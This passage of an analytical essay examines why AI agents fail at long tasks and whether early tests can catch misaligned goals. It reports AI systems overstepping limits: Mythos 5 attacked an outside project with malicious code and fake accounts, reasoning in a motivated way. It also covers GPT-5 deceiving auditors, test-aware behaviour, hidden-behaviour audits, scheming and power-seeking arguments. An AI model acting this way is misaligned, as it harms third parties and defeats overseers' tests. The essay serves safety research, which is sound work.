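An agent can also fail at a long task while keeping to its goal. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show how little it takes. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. With 99% reliability and 100 steps, that is

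0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

so the agent fails nearly two thirds of the time. The longest task it can complete half the time is

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps, or about 69. If its reliability rises to 99.9%, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and its half-success length rises to about 693. Less than one extra percentage point per step has made it able to do tasks ten times as long, although it is no more committed to them than before.

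To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge and included no competing goal. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce that result, but the model's accuracy on the first turn was well above that, so it must have fallen during the task.

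The models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, and models made more errors as that share rose. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This resembles the drift in the simulated fund, where agents also continued what they found in their history. If the two have the same cause, imitating the past can damage both an agent's aim and its execution. Reasoning helped less reliably in the fund, possibly because an agent that inherited a badly run fund had to sell the wrong shares as well as resist the bad example.

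Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If the steps were independent, the per-step reliabilities would be about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A reliability gap of less than 0.2 percentage points, too small for a short test to detect, can therefore produce an 18-fold difference in length.

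### What correcting mistakes changes

The calculation assumes that the agent never recovers from an error, but real agents often do. A coding agent that breaks something can run the tests, see the failure and fix it.

Suppose an agent goes off course at 1% of steps, as before, but once it is off course it has a 20% chance at each step of noticing and getting back. In the long run, it will be on course for

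0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

of the time, however long the task is.

| Steps | Chance of being on course without corrections | Chance of being on course with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% |

Some mistakes are permanent, such as sending money to the wrong account. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps and one mistake in ten is permanent, it makes a permanent one at 0.1% of steps and has a 37% chance of avoiding them all for 1,000 steps. Longer tasks are therefore still more likely to fail, but the chance of success falls about as much over 1,000 steps as it would over 100 if every mistake were permanent.

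Correction also makes it harder to separate persistence from skill, because an agent needs to remember its goal and recognise its mistake in order to get back on course. The 20% in this example therefore depends on both persistence and skill. Soares also calls this steering back after a setback "wanting".

### What longer time horizons show

METR measures progress on long tasks by a model's 50% time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes an expert two hours in a few minutes, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the task and doesn't measure how long the model can work unattended.

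GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented METR's latest results, from a set of tests with much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

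The trend is more certain than the individual figures. Cotra's 12-hour estimate had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours because the tests contained few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

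METR's results suggest that GPT-5 had the skills for some tasks and lacked them for others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If random slips gave every attempt an even chance of failure, GPT-5 would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 2% of tasks. Drift from the goal would also tend to vary between attempts, although a task could contain something that distracts the agent every time.

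### More skill, more persistence or better scaffolding?

METR tests each model inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its work. METR chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it to fix spurious failures. Higher scores can therefore come from better scaffolds as well as better models.

Scaffolding can supply some of the persistence that a model lacks. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to supervise agents that were searching for answers to questions. In one example, an agent had already found the actress it needed but kept searching for information about the same film. Without changing the agents themselves, the supervisor raised scores by 6.66 points when it intervened less than once per question on average, and the gain reached 17.11 points when it intervened more often. The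 supervisor may have contributed better ideas as well as reminders, so the gain may not come entirely from persistence.

An agent that is made to keep to its plan can still fail at its task. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) illustrates this with a small experiment in which an ordinary program stored an agent's plan while the agent played an unfamiliar game. With the stored plan, the agent never abandoned it. Without the store, the agent departed from its plan at every step that the test scored. This is partly true by design, since an agent can't follow a plan it no longer has. More tellingly, no agent completed a single level in 52 runs, with or without the store.

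Scores may also be rising because developers train models for particular kinds of task. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that an important range of task lengths held only 14 tasks, most of them cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning projects, which developers deliberately train models to do. METR (2026) later expanded the whole set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours.

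Models do much worse on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in METR's latest tests its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results look more like poor judgement than drift from the goal, but final grades alone can't show which caused the failures.

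Benchmarks that keep an agent running for a long time come closer to measuring persistence. Menon and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business in which even capable models of early 2025 sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens. Agents can also fail to persist by stopping early, as they often did on the newer AutoLab benchmark. The simulated fund couldn't reveal this kind of failure because the simulation controlled when a run ended.

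### Has persistence kept up with skill?

Language model agents seem to have been able to keep to a simple goal, given in firm instructions, before they could complete long tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could return to its assigned goal after 90,000 tokens of pursuing another, and Arike and colleagues noted that agents at about that time could solve problems that took experts an hour. The length of tasks that agents can complete has since grown to about a working week. The best models at the time already showed close to zero drift under direct pressure, so they had little room to improve.

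Persistence lags behind competence when an agent has to go against its own history or, as on AutoLab, decide for itself whether it has finished. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash could run the fund well when they managed it from the start, but they could not resist a predecessor's example when they took over. GPT-5.1 did better after a takeover than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so differences in training may matter as much as general skill.

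This answer is tentative because researchers have measured drift and time horizons on different tasks, and the models in the drift tests are well behind those of late 2026. To compare the two directly, researchers could give several generations of models the same long tasks twice, once with the goal stated only at the start and once with regular reminders. If the reminders helped less with each generation, persistence would be catching up with skill. If they made little difference even to the older models, most of the progress on those tasks would have come from skill.

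## What could early tests for misaligned goals catch under each order?

Developers can test weaker models, or early checkpoints of a model still in training, long before they have a system that could do serious harm. If they find no sign of a misaligned goal, how much they learn depends on whether such a goal would have formed by then. Coming "first" here means appearing at a smaller scale when developers test weaker models, and earlier in training when they test checkpoints.

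### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a company's later models will have misaligned goals, and they test an early one. If goals come first and the later models will turn out badly, the early model already has the goal and pursues it clumsily. A fairly good test might then come back clean only 30% of the time. If the later models will turn out well, it might come back clean 90% of the time, with false alarms making up the rest. Bayes' rule gives the chance of misaligned goals after a clean result:

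(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 ≈ 8%

If competence comes first, the early model doesn't yet have a misaligned goal for even a very good test to detect. The test comes back clean 90% of the time whether or not later models will have misaligned goals, so the result leaves the chance that they will at 20%.

Testers who don't know which order holds have to average the probability of a clean result over both. If they think the two orders are equally likely, that probability is 0.6 for a system that will later pursue misaligned goals.

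| Assumed order | Chance of misaligned goals after a clean test | Chance after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| Goals first | 8% | 64% |
| Either, equally likely | 14% | 50% |
| Competence first | 20% | 20% |

Repeating the test helps only a little. In the middle row, three quarters of the remaining 14% comes from the possibility that the goal will develop later, which no test of an early model can reduce. Five clean results in a row would lower the total only to about 11%, and a thousand would hardly lower it further. Even this small reduction assumes that the tests are independent, but a test that misses a goal once will often miss it again for the same reason.

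### Clumsy attempts

Early tests are more likely to catch misaligned goals if goals emerge before competence, provided testers count attempts as well as successes. A half-trained maze agent that heads for the wrong object but gets lost on the way still reveals something about its goal.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each of which specified a permitted target. It recorded how far each model went against third parties, in five stages from looking into one to trying to deliver malicious code to it.

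| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it stopped short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
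| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, and a test that counted only deliveries would pass both. But GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on outsiders, and it mostly gave up because of practical obstacles it met or expected. Opus 5.5 never reached that stage. GPT-5.5's successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did try to deliver attacks, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that greater capability may partly explain the rise. If so, GPT-5.5's failed attempts were a warning that appeared before the models had the necessary skill.

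The warning is less clear than the percentages make it look. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might have acted differently if it had believed the targets were real. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, which may have lowered its score.

### Whose goal was it?

These attempts don't show that any of the models had a misaligned goal of its own. The July incident is the best case to examine because investigators have studied it so closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Mythos 5 went beyond the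 intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's first report on the incident, which counted 19 cases in 122 attempts by AI agents at two exercises. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

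Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. To test whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary that the model uses to remember earlier work in a long task. They took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. They also asked it about the same situation in separate conversations.

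With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models also attacked in some situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. For several of them, the mismatch was weaker when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

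Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Some of its arguments were circular, such as that the exercise must have a solution and this was the only route left. Every clearly invalid argument that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, although they say this is hard to establish.

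That makes the incident mainly a case of competent pursuit of an assigned goal, with too little regard for its limits. But if the model puts finishing its task above avoiding harm to outsiders in many settings, without being told to, then "finish whatever I am given" is arguably a goal of its own, in a form its developers didn't want. Testers could use outcome devaluation to check what the attack was for, by telling the model halfway through that the flag no longer mattered. If the model stopped, the attack had served the assigned task, but if it continued, some other aim would be a better explanation.

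Other recent cases also point to assigned goals. In four similar incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude had access to the open internet because of a misconfiguration, but it falsely believed it was in a simulation without internet access because the testers had told it so. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes deceived people, for example by giving auditors false measurements, but that this depended heavily on the goals in its system prompt.

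Testing only for a model's own misaligned goals could therefore miss a danger. An obedient model can do harm if it pursues every assignment past the point where its user would want it to stop. Testers would need to vary the assignment and make the permitted methods fail, because a model that can finish a task within the rules has no reason to break them.

### Finding a goal that arrived late

If competence comes first, testers have to look for misaligned goals in models that are already capable. Researchers have practised this by training hidden aims into finished models and asking others to find them. In these experiments, competence comes first because the researchers add the aims afterwards.

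*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an early example of testing for misaligned goals, by Samuel Marks and others from the same year. One team trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, tried to find it. Several succeeded, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

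*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger version of the exercise. The researchers trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each version, in one of two ways, not to admit to the behaviour. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined the resulting 56 models. After each investigation, it could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

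Using only ordinary conversation, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. Its best tool had another model write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models trained on examples. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model more honest, reduced the agent's overall success rate to 22.3%.

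Applying these rates to the earlier calculation gives a rough idea of what an audit of the right model could establish. That calculation assumed a 20% chance of a misaligned goal and a 90% chance that a harmless model comes back clean. If the audit detects such a goal 35.5% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance of a misaligned goal to about 15%. With the best tool, it falls to about 10%. These estimates probably overstate what an audit could establish, because Sheshadri and colleagues' agent knew that each model had something to find.

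The models show the hidden behaviours without being prompted to, so in one sense the behaviours are their own. But researchers planted them, and some, such as flattery, are more habits than goals. The audits therefore measure how well people can find hidden behaviours, and give no evidence about whether or when ordinary training produces them.

Auditors also face a limit that better tools may not remove, because they cannot responsibly test a model by giving it a real opportunity to turn against its developers and succeed. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) calls situations that offer such an opportunity "dangerous inputs." Testers have to infer how a model would behave in them from its behavior in safer cases. A weak model encounters few dangerous inputs because it could rarely succeed. If competence comes first, the model may meet its first real opportunity soon after acquiring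 a misaligned goal, when its record of good behavior dates from before it had that goal.

### A short warning

If goals and competence develop together, an early test can catch a misaligned goal, but only if developers run it at the right time. Suppose that, during training, a test could first detect the goal four days before the model could pursue it dangerously. Developers who test every 20 days have a one in five chance of testing within those four days.

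Testing every four days would guarantee it, but would require 25 tests. If each test had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, 93% of harmless runs would set off at least one. Developers would need a second, more careful test after each alarm, or they would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

Early tests may give only a short warning. Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse whose aim and abilities changed together abruptly, and a test just before that change would have revealed little about what came next. It is not known whether large language models acquire goals this abruptly.

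Releases are even further apart than checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated length of task it could complete was more than twice as long. If a goal became both detectable and dangerous within one such doubling, there might be no released model in between to test. After finding the problem, developers could at least go back through saved checkpoints to see what preceded it, which could help them watch for the same signs in the next run.

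### Goals and situational awareness

A model with a misaligned goal may pass a behavioural test if it recognises the test and expects good behaviour to protect its goal. A related dispute is therefore whether, during training, a model forms its own goals before or after it gains situational awareness, which is knowledge that it is an AI system being trained, tested or deployed. If the goals form first, there is a period when behavioural tests can expose them, but there may be no such period if situational awareness comes first.

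Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, described a kind of race in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*:

1. Early in training, a model acquires rough proxy goals that usually lead to a high reward.
2. Further training corrects these proxies where they lower the reward. It also teaches the model more about the world, including how training works.
3. If the proxies come to match the intended goal first, the model ends up aligned.
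4. If the model first comes to understand training, and by then has a different long-term goal, it has a reason to perform well for the sake of that goal. Its reward is then high whatever the goal is, so training no longer corrects it.

Hubinger thought the last outcome quite likely, because each correction to a nearly accurate proxy improves performance a little less than the one before, while knowledge of the world stays useful. Hubinger also gave a version of the argument in which the order doesn't matter. It assumes that training tends to find the simplest model that performs well, whatever path it takes. Many different long-term goals would produce the same good performance, and few of them match the intended one.

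Carlsmith's 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, considers both orders for schemers, which are models that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period whose results training rewards. If such a goal forms before situational awareness, developers have some time to look for it and train it away before the model learns that good behaviour would protect the goal. The goal could also form after situational awareness. A model that understands training could earn a high reward in pursuit of almost any long-term goal, so training might instil one because it motivates good performance. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently sophisticated, goal-directed models trained with fairly standard methods.

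In a 2023 forum post, *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, David Wheaton gave a far lower estimate. He argued that a language model learns so much in pretraining about what people want that it will understand the intended goal before it has long-term goals of its own. Later training can then raise the model's reward most easily by directing it towards that goal. Wheaton therefore expected the model to want what its developers want by the time it knows enough about its situation to scheme.

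Much depends on whether an agent that understands the intended goal also adopts it. In CoinRun, an agent that fully understood that its developers wanted it to get the coin would still have earned the same reward by running to the right. Wheaton's argument is more convincing where training includes many cases in which the intended goal and the alternatives call for different behavior. For very long tasks, such cases are expensive to produce and hard to judge.

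Mythos 5 also shows that understanding need not control behaviour, since it attacked even when it could describe the attack as harmful and out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. The attacks are evidence against the idea that models quickly adopt what they understand, but they come only from cybersecurity exercises and don't show that Mythos 5 had a long-term goal of any kind.

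A model can also recognise a test without knowing what the testers want. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises a test of alignment but wrongly concludes that the way to score well is to follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. Such a model has developed situational awareness before understanding the intended goal, the reverse of the order Wheaton expects. OpenAI also found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, its models' reasoning about tests and training was in some scenarios so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether a model believed it was in either.

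### Reasoning about one's own training

The evidence most relevant to this dispute comes from standard behavioural tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, ran on the language model GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might change later models. For example, it considered that a bad action could be rewarded and so become more likely in future. Nobody had tried to make it do this, and the tasks did not mention training.

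Højmark and Newman call this update-aware reasoning. It concerns them because a model would need it to protect a misaligned goal from training. GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. No prompt told it to shape its successors, so this is a better candidate than the Mythos 5 attack for a goal of the model's own, though not a misaligned one. Alternatively, the model may have been repeating ideas from its training text about how a responsible AI should think, without much effect on what it did. To rule this out, researchers could tell the model that nothing it does will be used for training and check whether its choices change.

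Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of elaborate thinking about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning, which would place it after the model had become fairly competent. But they studied a finished model, so they can't tell whether it already had its goals when it began to reason this way. They argue researchers should look for such reasoning throughout training, not only at the final checkpoint.

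Situational awareness is already making clean results harder to interpret. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, but it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. Newer Claude models made far fewer attacks but were also much more aware that the exercises might be tests of alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is due to better alignment. If a test comes so late that a model recognises it and would behave well whatever its goals, a clean result is equally likely whether or not those goals are misaligned. The chance of misaligned goals then stays at 20%, as it does after a clean result from a test run too early.

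### Power-seeking without good judgement

A model can be excellent at some of the skills a goal requires and poor at others, but most of these arguments treat competence as one thing. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that this unevenness could create a danger earlier than people usually expect.

Standard accounts of AI takeover assume a rational power-seeker, which acts only when its plan has a reasonable chance of success. Such a system would wait until it was very capable. Taylor's argument has roughly these steps:

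1. Imitating characters and being rewarded for gaining control of things could give a model a tendency to seek power for its own sake.
2. Models are much better at bounded tasks with a checkable result, such as hacking, than at judging whether an action would help a broader plan.
3. So a model could carry out a dangerous action successfully as part of a plan that had no chance of working.
4. That could happen before any model was capable of a rational attempt to take power.

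On this account, the goal and some of the skills come before the judgement to use them well. People often argue that an AI with almost any goal would seek power because power is useful for so many things, a claim called instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences of this claim and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument that AI will disempower humanity. The first step of this account avoids that objection, because Taylor's model could seek power without a good reason to.

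Taylor supports the argument with three imagined scenarios, which show that the argument is coherent but not how likely it is. The Mythos 5 incident illustrates part of the argument. The maintainer had no connection to the exercise, so even a successful attack was unlikely to have led to the flag. The model was skilled at the steps but bad at judging whether they would help it find the flag. However, nothing in the investigation suggests that it wanted power.

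Taylor's argument gives testers a reason not to be reassured when a model's plans are foolish. A test that measured only whether a model could take over would pass a model whose plan was hopeless, even if the plan included a cyberattack that would work. Taylor therefore recommends paying more attention to option control, which means limiting what an AI system can do. This would reduce the harm from a misguided attempt whether or not a test had found the tendency behind it.

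### Choosing tests for an unknown order

Behavioural tests are easy to run and need no theory of how a model works. They work best when a model has formed a goal but still pursues it poorly and does not recognise the test. Scoring each stage of an attempt, as AISI did, makes the tests useful earlier. More realistic tests stay useful for longer, because they give the model fewer signs that it is being tested.

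Probes could in principle find a goal that a model isn't acting on, so situational awareness is less of an obstacle to them. But they can also pick up outcomes that the model knows about and doesn't pursue. To train a probe, testers need examples of what they are looking for. The weak results of the internal tools in *AuditBench* are a reason for caution, although those tools were not strictly probes.

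Checkpoint studies apply either kind of test throughout training. They are the only one of the three methods that could show directly whether goal-directedness or competence comes first. They are useful even when earlier tests found no problem, since they can reveal a change that a test of the finished model would miss.

| Order | Behavioural tests | Probes | Checkpoint studies |
|---|---|---|---|
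| Goals first | Can catch clumsy attempts in weak models | May find a target before the behaviour is clear | Show when the goal formed and whether retraining removed it |
| Competence first | Say little until the goal forms, and less again if the model recognises the test | Have nothing to find early, but may help with capable models | Have to continue to the end of training and through any later stage |
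| Both together | Work for a short time | Work for a short time, perhaps starting slightly earlier | Have to be close together |
| Situational awareness before own goals | May never give a clear answer | Become the main hope, if they can be made reliable | Can show whether behaviour changed when awareness appeared |

Researchers could run AISI's simulated exercises on a series of checkpoints from one model, and give each checkpoint a matching exercise that permits the same kind of attack. The permitted version would measure skill, and the original would measure the tendency to break the limits. If the model attacked outsiders as soon as it could attempt anything, the tendency would have come before the skill. If it first became good at permitted attacks and left outsiders alone until late in training, the skill would have come first, and clean results from early checkpoints would not have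 predicted the finished model's behavior.
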